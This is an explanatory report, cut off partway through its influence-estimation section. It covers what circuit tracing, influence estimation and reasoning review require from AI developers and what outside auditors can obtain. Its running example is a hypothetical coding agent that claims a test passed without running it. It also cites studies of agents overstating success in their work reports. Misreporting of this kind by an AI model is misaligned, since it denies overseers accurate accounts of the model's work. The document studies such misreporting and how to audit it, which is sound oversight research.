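# What circuit tracing, influence estimation and reasoning review require from an AI developer, and what outside auditors can get

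## What auditors can be given and what the three methods explain

A large language model is a program that takes text, such as a question, an instruction or the record of a half-finished job, and continues it piece by piece. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell models that write software, operate other programs and work for long stretches without a person watching each step. A model's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer, so when it does something odd or harmful, nobody can look up the reason in the code.

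Researchers have three main ways to investigate why a model behaved as it did. Circuit tracing reconstructs which internal features caused an output, and through which paths. Influence estimation approximates how the model would behave if its developer had added, removed or reweighted a given training example. In reasoning review, the simplest of the three, a person or another program reads the text the model wrote before it answered or acted.

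All three methods need materials that developers mostly keep private. This is a problem for auditors, the people or organizations outside the developer who check a model or the developer's claims about it. However skilled they are, they can apply a method only to the materials they can get.

### The materials and how they arise

Training begins with the pretraining corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model has to predict each token from the ones before it. The model is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which start out random.

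For each batch of text the training software computes a loss L, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that in fact came next. It then works backwards through the chain of arithmetic to obtain the gradient, the rate at which L changes as each weight changes. Finally it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient and η for the step size. The software repeats this update many times, and the developer saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

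The developer then post-trains the model on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data: example conversations, ratings of the model's answers, and tasks on which an automatic grader rewards success. Post-training updates the weights with the same kind of gradient step as the earlier training. "Training corpus" covers the data from both stages.

The weights stay fixed while the model is in use. As the tokens of a request pass through the model's layers, each layer computes intermediate values called activations. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It normally discards the activations afterwards.

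Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. The full text of that reasoning is the raw trace. Users often see a summarised trace instead, which is a shortened version usually written by another model.

The developer's servers also keep logs. If a model operates other programs, these logs can include the commands it issued and the results it got back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists such system logs among the materials a company could open to an auditor, along with model internals, training documentation, records of computing use, internal reports and interviews with staff.

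### What an auditor can derive from what

Of the items on that list, the weights let an auditor generate the most data. With the weights, the code that runs them and enough hardware, an auditor can compute the activations for any text and the gradient of any output, and can have the model write as many new traces as needed.

Using a model doesn't change its weights, so they hold no record of past runs unless the developer later trained on the logs. Tracing a new run is no substitute, because the software draws tokens at random and the files and websites the model worked with may have changed. But an auditor who has both the weights and the complete logged text of a run can recompute internal values that nobody stored, because the same weights applied to the same tokens give the same activations, up to rounding error.

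Auditors cannot recover the full training corpus from a model's weights. Each weight is the sum of many small training updates, and the sum does not record which document contributed which part. Models memorise some passages, and outsiders have extracted training text through ordinary queries, but a passage they fail to extract may still have been in the corpus.

Researchers have used model weights to find rough substitutes for missing training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, took the weights of a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and used gradients to select public web documents that would push the first set of weights towards the second. On a news-classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with randomly chosen documents and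 88% for the expert benchmark. The selected documents are a useful substitute for the missing data, but they are not evidence that any particular document was in it. *WARP* (2026) estimates only the proportions of different kinds of text in the training mixture. Its best variant had a mean absolute error of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2-Small, both tiny models by present standards.

An auditor who wants the documents themselves, or the record of what a model did on a given day, therefore has to get them from whoever kept them.

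### Levels of access

The argument over what auditors should receive goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). They took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and computer security and added their own terms, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | What the auditor can do | What becomes possible |
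|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches for prompts that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals, such as token probabilities | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model through the developer's systems, without copying the weights | Attacks that use gradients, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
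| White-box | Inspect, run and alter the model freely | The same techniques, plus copying the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Examine data, code, documentation and internal test results | Checks on the training data and on the developer's methods |

The last row is separate from the others because even full access to the weights does not let an auditor examine the training data, and the full training corpus does not let them inspect activations.

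Public information in early 2024 suggested that outside audits of the leading models had relied almost entirely on black-box access. Casper and colleagues objected that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so the results depend on which ones the evaluator thinks to try. Black-box testing can therefore prove that a failure exists, but it provides little evidence that a model has none.

They illustrate the point with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An evaluator worried that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can't rule this out by comparing answers, however many they compare. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had identified as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way, although the authors admit that such methods are imperfect.

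Developers have reasons to resist giving auditors more access. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The concern about leaks is harder to dismiss, because even log-probabilities, a limited form of grey-box access, can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

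In later work, Charnock and colleagues split "access" further into access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets, and they grade each one. For training data, the lowest grade of disclosure covers details such as excluded topics and websites. The middle grade adds the proportion of material with both harmless and dangerous uses. The highest adds figures for the dataset's composition, an account of how the company selected and filtered the data, and "controlled querying", but not a copy of the dataset.

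In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) replace the black-box and white-box categories with a scale of access that runs from the output text through the token probabilities to the hidden layers, starting with the last. They also vary the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own analysis model, and find that the value of deeper access depends on the audit task.

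Papers use the access labels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify the raw trace as black-box access because the model writes it as text, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues call fine-tuning a white-box technique, Charnock and colleagues treat it as mostly grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues include it in outside-the-box access. A reader who learns only that an evaluator had "grey-box access" can't tell whether the evaluator saw a raw trace, so audit reports would do better to list the materials the evaluator received.

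### Who the auditors are

By comparison, a developer's own staff can in principle use all of these materials and ask the colleague who built the training run. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with the model), Anthropic described using attribution graphs, the diagrams that circuit tracing produces, in its own assessment of the model. But staff lack independence because their employer wants to release the product.

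Contracted evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, are specialist organisations that test models by agreement with the developer. They may see a model before its release, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Brundage and colleagues observe that an evaluator must stay on good terms with the company to get access to its next model, which puts implicit pressure on the evaluator to soften its findings.

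Academic researchers have fewer obligations to the developer and usually get less access from it. Many use the same public interface as customers. Others study open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This gives them white-box access to the model, but the training data are often not public.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ technical staff and test models before release. Brundage and colleagues cite the institutes' exercises with Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of deeper access than most evaluators receive. These exercises also depended on the developers' cooperation. A regulator, by contrast, enforces rules, and its right to see material depends on its legal powers. It may have little technical capacity of its own. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit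 and keep enough specialists, and they propose that private auditors do the work under public supervision.

The distance between insiders and outsiders was wide at the start of 2026. Outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, raw traces or model internals, according to Brundage and colleagues. The most generous pilots they knew of had offered:

- testing through an interface, including versions of a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests
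- raw traces, typically for a limited time or as fixed examples
- some unpublished documentation and one staff interview
- private assurances from the company on specific points

Time was short as well. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, by the account of Charnock and colleagues.

One proposed remedy is to embed evaluators inside the company. Goyal and colleagues describe the choice as a spectrum, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to a large body of more independent auditors who see less.

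### One question, three explanations

In a hypothetical case, a company asks a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands, to fix a bug in a program. The agent changes the code and reports that the test passed, but the log contains no command that runs the test. Why did the agent report that it passed?

The event is invented, but similar ones are familiar. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of the agents' actions. It found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, a category much broader than invented test results. In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated the success of the task.

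Narrower counts can be far lower. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave coding agents small, staged tasks, and in 12 runs most configurations never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut. The paper also includes a check very close to the hypothetical case. It compares each final message with the agent's command log and counts the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any.

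A log of this kind establishes that the report was false, but not why. Asking the model is a poor way to find the cause because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Each of the three methods addresses a different question about the case.

Circuit tracing tries to identify the computation that produced an output. It starts from the word "passed" and works backwards through the model. It might find an internal feature that wrongly marks the test as complete, or features for the way work reports usually end, with nothing about the test feeding into them.

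**Which data made the model like this?** Influence estimation looks for the training examples that made such a report more likely. The pretraining corpus may contain many descriptions of software changes that end by saying all tests pass. Post-training may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues warn that if an evaluator credits a claimed success without checking the records, it rewards the report rather than the work, and training on its feedback may reinforce the habit.

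The model's raw reasoning trace might contain a decision to skip the test because the test was slow, or a mistaken statement that the test had already run. It might also not mention the test.

These answers can all be true at once. A grader's rewards could have built the habit, a particular set of features could have carried it out, and the trace could contain no mention of either. But the methods need different material. Circuit tracing needs the weights and the text of the run, influence estimation needs the weights and the training corpus, and reasoning review needs a saved copy of the raw trace.

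## How circuit tracing works and what it needs from the model

An auditor can recompute a model's activations from a logged run, but these are a huge set of unlabeled numbers. Circuit tracing turns some of them into a diagram that people can read.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers for each token, where d is the model's width, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the attention pattern sets how much each token takes from each earlier one. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately.

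An MLP consists of simple units called neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. This probably happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. To address this problem, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs and traced the computation through it. They developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

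### Training the substitute

Researchers first run the model over a large sample of text and record the inputs and outputs of the MLP in every layer. The sample has to be broad enough to resemble what the model will handle, but it doesn't have to be the whole training corpus. Ameisen and colleagues used about 3 billion tokens for their largest run on the 18-layer model and about 16 billion for their largest on Haiku. For Haiku, they mixed pretraining and fine-tuning data.

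The recordings take up a lot of disk space. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from Llama-3.2-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, on 300 million tokens of public web text for *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for this kind of training. The activations took up roughly 20 terabytes, or about 4 after compression.

The researchers then use the recordings to train a cross-layer transcoder. Its encoder turns the residual stream into features:

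aᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at layer i, Eᵢ is the encoder matrix for that layer, and aᵢ lists the activations of the layer's features. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. From the features of layer j and all the layers before it, the transcoder reconstructs the output of the MLP in layer j:

ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼa₁ + D₂ⱼa₂ + … + Dⱼⱼaⱼ

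ŷⱼ is the reconstruction, and each decoder matrix Dᵢⱼ converts the features of layer i into a contribution to layer j. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷⱼ and the MLP's true output yⱼ, summed over the layers. It also penalises active features, so that most of them stay at zero for any given token.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of about 21.7%.

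A simpler design, the per-layer transcoder, reconstructs each layer only from that layer's own features. A concept that persists through the model appears as a chain of near-duplicate features. The cross-layer design collapses these chains, which shortens the diagrams, but it needs far more parameters. A feature in layer 1 needs a decoder vector for each of the L layers, a feature in layer 2 needs L − 1, and so on. With N features per layer and vectors of length d, the encoders hold NdL parameters and the decoders hold NdL(L + 1)/2.

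A cross-layer transcoder with 26 layers, a width of 2,304 and 16,384 features per layer has about 1.0 billion encoder parameters and 13.2 billion decoder parameters. These dimensions should match the smaller of two cross-layer transcoders published for Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model, since PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page lists that transcoder with 426,000 features and 26 × 16,384 is 425,984. If so, the transcoder is about seven times the nominal 2 billion parameters of the model it helps to explain.

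The problem gets worse with scale because the number of decoders in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released per-layer transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion models.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computing time for two open-weight models in hours on an H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Draye and colleagues report a run that took 17 hours on eight of these chips.

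| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.05 million | 300 million | 136 (actual) | Draye and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 (estimate) | Ameisen and colleagues |

The largest Haiku transcoder had six times as many features as the one in the last row and trained on more than five times as many tokens.

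### From one prompt to a graph

Replacing all the MLPs with the trained transcoder gives a replacement model. With the largest 18-layer transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out easy cases. Still, a replacement model whose top prediction differs half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular output.

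For each prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values from that run. The denominators rescale the numbers passing through each layer. At every layer and token, they also add back the error, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the error terms force the match.

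Freezing makes the connections between features linear, so the researchers can calculate the effect of one feature on another directly. The attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × Σⱼ d(s,j)ᵀ J(j→t) e(t)

where the sum runs over the layers j from the source's own layer to the one just before the target's.

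- a(s) is the activation of the source feature on this prompt.
- d(s,j) is the source's decoder vector for layer j, which is what one unit of the feature adds to the residual stream there. The ᵀ marks a transpose, which lets the vectors and the matrix multiply to a single number.
- J(j→t) is the Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. It relates the residual stream at layer j, at the source's token, to the residual stream at the target's layer and token, with attention patterns, normalisation and MLP outputs held constant.
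- e(t) is the target's encoder vector, the direction in the residual stream to which the target responds.

If a source feature has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the target feature's input, the edge weight is 1.2. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied.

The software runs a backward pass from each target node, which yields the edges from all of its sources at once. The compute needed for a graph therefore grows with the number of active features, and it is small for a short prompt on a small model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited attribution to the 7,500 most influential features. Attribution then took a few seconds on a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two on the 14-billion version.

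Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It rescales the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1, multiplies the values along every path to the output, and adds up the paths to get each node's total influence. It then drops the least influential nodes and edges. With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduced the behaviour explained by 20%. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, and a setting that pruned less left 236.

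After that, people have to work out what the remaining features represent. They read the passages on which each feature is most active, label it, and group features that play similar roles. This takes another large text sample and much labour, and the labels can be wrong. In arithmetic, the team could plot a feature's response to every sum of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in labels based on passages alone. For example, they had labelled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

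### Testing the graph

A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a feature's activation while the original model runs and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the open-source tracing library of that name, gives an example. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B answers Austin, and the graph contains a group of Texas features between the two cities. The team multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their original values. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. The model therefore appears to use a representation of the state as an intermediate step in finding the capital.

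Such demonstrations are weaker tests than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues note that, with attention frozen, an experiment on a direct edge will almost always succeed because it largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Only the effects further along the path are a real test. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values instead of setting them to zero, which would have been the natural test, and they usually reported the layer where the intervention had the largest effect.

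In a broader check, the researchers switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. That is good enough for choosing which experiments to run, but any single edge could easily be wrong.

### What the steps require from a developer

An auditor cannot do any of this through an interface that returns only text, even with token probabilities. If the developer provided files of recorded activations, the auditor could train a transcoder, see which features were active, and use probes. But to compute the edges, the auditor would still need the weights, or a system that runs backward passes on request, because the edges depend on how a change at one point in the model affects another.

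Testing a circuit requires still more access, because the auditor has to change the model's internal values during a run. A developer willing to let auditors inspect a model may be less willing to let them alter it. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access would allow all of these operations.

An auditor who receives the model's weights doesn't automatically receive a transcoder, and training one can take longer than the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's external evaluators had one week. Based on the estimate for Gemma 2 9B, training just the transcoder for that model in a week would take 23 H100 chips running continuously, and a frontier model would need many more.

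The developer may already have a trained substitute for its model. Anthropic presumably has one for Claude Opus 4.6, since it used attribution graphs in its own assessment of that model. Letting auditors use it would save them most of the cost. Draye and colleagues note that companies such as Anthropic do not release their training frameworks either, so outsiders have to write their own or borrow someone else's.

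If a borrowed transcoder has no feature for a concept, that concept's contribution ends up in the error nodes, where the auditor can measure its size but not see what it represents. The transcoder also has to suit the version of the model under audit, because post-training changes the activations. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a separate set of transcoders for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3. An auditor who relies on the developer's transcoder should therefore at least be able to measure its errors on the prompts that matter to the audit.

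### What outsiders do with open-weight models

Open-weight models present none of these obstacles. In May 2025, Anthropic released its method as free software, together with a web interface on Neuronpedia, a site for exploring model features (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can trace a prompt there without writing code.

Transcoders are large, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics card with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma 2 2B, which a free cloud notebook can provide, and up to 40 gigabytes for larger models. Users can download transcoders for several model families. For other models, they can train their own, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did for a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that accepts images.

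Some groups use the graphs as input to another program. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that predict a faulty step. *CodeCircuit* (2026) similarly uses graphs from Gemma 2 2B to try to infer whether code that a model wrote is correct.

The largest open-weight models with published tracing work appear to have about 27 billion parameters. By May 2026 the PyPI page listed per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) later used attribution graphs on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token.

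Prompts are also short. *CodeCircuit* skipped any over 550 characters. Neuronpedia limited prompts to 64 tokens when it added a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to its interface (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Each extra token adds active features, and the table of edges grows with the square of their number. An agent's log can run to many thousands of tokens, so memory is a practical barrier to tracing such a log even when the weights are public.

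### The missing attention circuits

Since the method freezes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information attention moved from one token to another but not why, and sometimes the reason is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off after a second "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show why attention went to that word. The reason is presumably that "Sally" had followed "Aunt" before.

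Multiple-choice questions are a more serious case. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph led back to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The team found many prompts on which this limitation made its graphs "essentially useless", and it chose its published case studies from prompts where attention mattered less.

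The research group OpenMOSS later filled part of the gap by training a readable substitute for attention as well as for the MLPs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia could produce graphs of this kind for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The interface lists which pairs of features led an attention component to attend from one token to another. An auditor would need the attention substitute as well as the transcoder.

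*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) analyzes the original model directly, without a substitute. It combines the weights with the activations from a single forward pass to identify the signals that determine where each attention head attends. This takes considerably less computation, but the auditor still needs access to the weights.

Developers could also simplify a model's attention before tracing it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to use far fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution on each edge then took 3.4 times fewer attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens. But the resulting graphs describe the retrained model, so auditors would benefit only if the developer deployed that version.

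### How far a graph describes the real model

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an attribution graph explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. Two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently inside. Ameisen and colleagues concede that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a different function and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

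They measured the problem by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Transcoders with more features did slightly worse on the direction of the effect and clearly worse on its size. Adding features helps a transcoder reproduce the model's outputs, but these results suggest it doesn't make the transcoder compute those outputs more like the model does.

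The cross-layer design can hide steps that the original model takes. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a per-layer transcoder produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer graph had Copenhagen features only in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up its answer by having Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers, the graph hides that process.

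Experiments on the original model are the best answer to the objection. If changing the Texas features switches the real Gemma's answer from Austin to Sacramento, this shows that those directions affect the answer, even if the transcoder got other things wrong. These experiments support only the links they test, so an auditor who receives a graph but cannot run experiments has to take most of it on trust.

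Graphs omit some of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from. A transcoder trained on ordinary text does worst on unusual inputs like this one, which are often the inputs that interest auditors. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. A model may invent a fact because its "can't answer" features were suppressed, and a graph of active features would not include them.

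Circuit tracing may not always need a transcoder. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues that many transcoder features are essentially single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on their measures, though they expected graphs built from raw neurons to be useful too. If neurons are good enough, auditors won't need to train a transcoder, but they will still need the weights or an equivalent service, and the ability to intervene on the model.

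### The agent that reported a passing test

To trace why the coding agent in the earlier example reported a passing test, an auditor would need the exact version of the model and every token it had processed up to the word "passed". Those tokens include the developer's hidden instructions, the output of each command and the raw trace. A summarised trace would not work, because different text produces different activations. The auditor would also need a transcoder suited to this version of the model.

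The run would be too long to trace every active feature. If the log had 50,000 tokens and about 235 features were active on each, as with the largest Haiku transcoder, there would be nearly 12 million active features. The software would have to trace only the few thousand with the most influence on the output and count the rest as unexplained.

It would help to ask more narrowly why the model preferred "passed" to a word that would have begun an honest report. The auditor could trace this because the library can attribute the difference between two output scores. The auditor could also compare the log with a second one, identical except that the agent does run the test and it passes. Features active in only one of the two logs are good candidates for tracking whether the test ran, and the comparison would also reveal features that were suppressed in the original run.

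Suppose the auditor finds a feature that is active whenever a test has not been run, including while the model writes "passed". If strengthening this feature makes the model say that it ran no test, the model had the relevant information but other features outweighed it, which would look more like a misreport than a mistake. If instead a feature for completed tests is active, and suppressing it removes the claim, the model was probably treating the test as done.

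Finding neither would not settle much, because the information might be in the error nodes, or the crucial step might be that attention passed over the part of the log where a test result should have been. A graph also explains only one token. To explain why the agent skipped the test earlier in the run, the auditor would have to trace the point at which the agent chose a different command.

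## How influence estimation works and why it needs the training corpus

Circuit tracing can show how a model arrived at an output, but not what in its training made it work that way. To test whether a document influenced the output, a developer could delete it from the corpus, retrain the model and check whether the output had become less likely. Testing every document in a corpus of 365 million this way would take 365 million training runs.

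Influence functions estimate the result of this experiment from one trained model, without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers adopted them in 2017. They still require the training documents, because each estimate depends on how the model responds to a document's text.

### The formula

Suppose that training has found the weights θ with the lowest average loss over N examples. If one example z then counts for slightly more, by an amount ε, the best weights shift by about

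Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

An auditor wants to know what this shift does to a particular output. The query is a prompt together with the completion that the auditor wants to explain, and f is the log-probability of that completion. The influence of z is the change in f per unit of ε:

I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇f is the gradient of f, or the query's gradient for short.
- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example z. Training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
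- H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian. It holds the second derivatives of the average loss over the whole corpus, and it measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move away from their best values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movements that would damage the model's other predictions and enlarges movements that would not.

Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing z to ε = −1/N.

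In a small example, a model has two weights and 1,000 training examples. The query's gradient is (2, 1), so a small increase in the first weight raises the completion's probability twice as much as the same increase in the second. The loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, with no interaction between them. H⁻¹ therefore multiplies the first component of a gradient by 0.25 and the second by 2.

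| Document | Gradient ∇L | Score without H⁻¹ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, −0.5) | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| B | (−1, −2) | 4.0 | 4.5 |

For document B, the influence is (2 × 0.25 × 1) + (1 × 2 × 2) = 4.5. A second copy of B would raise the log-probability by 4.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0045, making the completion about 0.45% more likely. Document A acts mostly on the first weight, which can move very little because of the other examples. If the auditor ignored this curvature, A would seem more influential than B.

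### From two weights to billions

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. H may also have no usable inverse, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) works around both problems for models of up to 52 billion parameters. It replaces H with the related Gauss-Newton matrix and adds a small constant to the diagonal, which guarantees an inverse. It then approximates the result using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

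EK-FAC treats each layer of the model separately. For a single token, the gradient of each weight in a layer is the product of two numbers, an activation entering the layer and a backward signal at its output. EK-FAC records how the activations vary together and how the backward signals vary together. This takes two matrices, both much smaller than the full matrix that would cover every pair of weights. It then finds the main directions of variation in each and measures how much the real gradients vary along every combination of them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, EK-FAC stores about 352 million numbers, while the full matrix would have 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries.

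Fitting EK-FAC requires the model's weights and a sample of its training text, and an auditor has to do it only once per model. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used 100,000 documents for each of the two models it studied.

The auditor next runs the query through the model, computes its gradient with a backward pass and multiplies the gradient by the inverse curvature. This step takes little compute. Computing the gradients of the candidate documents takes much more, because each document needs its own forward and backward pass.

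For an 8-billion-parameter model, each of these gradients takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. Multiplying a gradient by a fixed matrix can turn it into a much shorter list of numbers while roughly preserving the products between gradients. Compressing the full gradient directly to about 4,000 numbers would need a matrix of 128 terabytes. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a technique called LoGra, which compresses the activations and the backward signals before combining them, so it needs matrices of only about 1 gigabyte and never has to build the full gradient.

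Once the compressed gradients are on disk, scoring a new query is a similarity search. The software multiplies the query's compressed gradient by each stored one and sorts the documents by score.

| Step | Weights | Training text | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the curvature | Yes | A sample | None |
| Compute the query's gradient | Yes | No | The exact text of the run |
| Compute the documents' gradients | Yes | Every candidate document | Optimiser state and earlier checkpoints help |
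| Compress and store them | No | No | Disk space |
| Score the documents | No | No | The stored gradients |
| Interpret the ranking | No | The top-ranked documents | None |
| Check it by retraining | Initial weights or a checkpoint | The whole corpus | Training code, settings and computing time |

The optimiser is the program that updates the weights during training. Common optimisers keep a running average of each weight's squared gradient and use it to scale that weight's updates. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) used these averages to correct the documents' gradients, but the gain was small once the gradients were also corrected for curvature. In the paper's main test of influence, the score was 0.85% without the averages and 0.87% with them. An auditor could therefore do without the averages or estimate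 them from a sample of gradients.

Missing checkpoints probably matter more. A model may learn a common fact early in training, after which documents that state it barely change the loss. Their gradients at the final checkpoint are then close to zero, even though they taught the model the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect this is one reason their method found fewer relevant documents for the most frequent facts. Some methods instead add up gradient products from several checkpoints, but they only work if the developer kept those checkpoints.

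### What a search costs

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and a backward pass about 4, so computing gradients over a whole corpus takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Chang and colleagues searched 160 billion tokens using a model with 8 billion parameters. Computing the gradients for a search of that size takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, the same as one training pass over the corpus. They trained their model for two passes, so the gradients took about half as much computation as the training.

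Grosse and colleagues could not store the gradients of every document, so a full search for each new query would have taken as much compute as pretraining. They tried two ways to avoid this.

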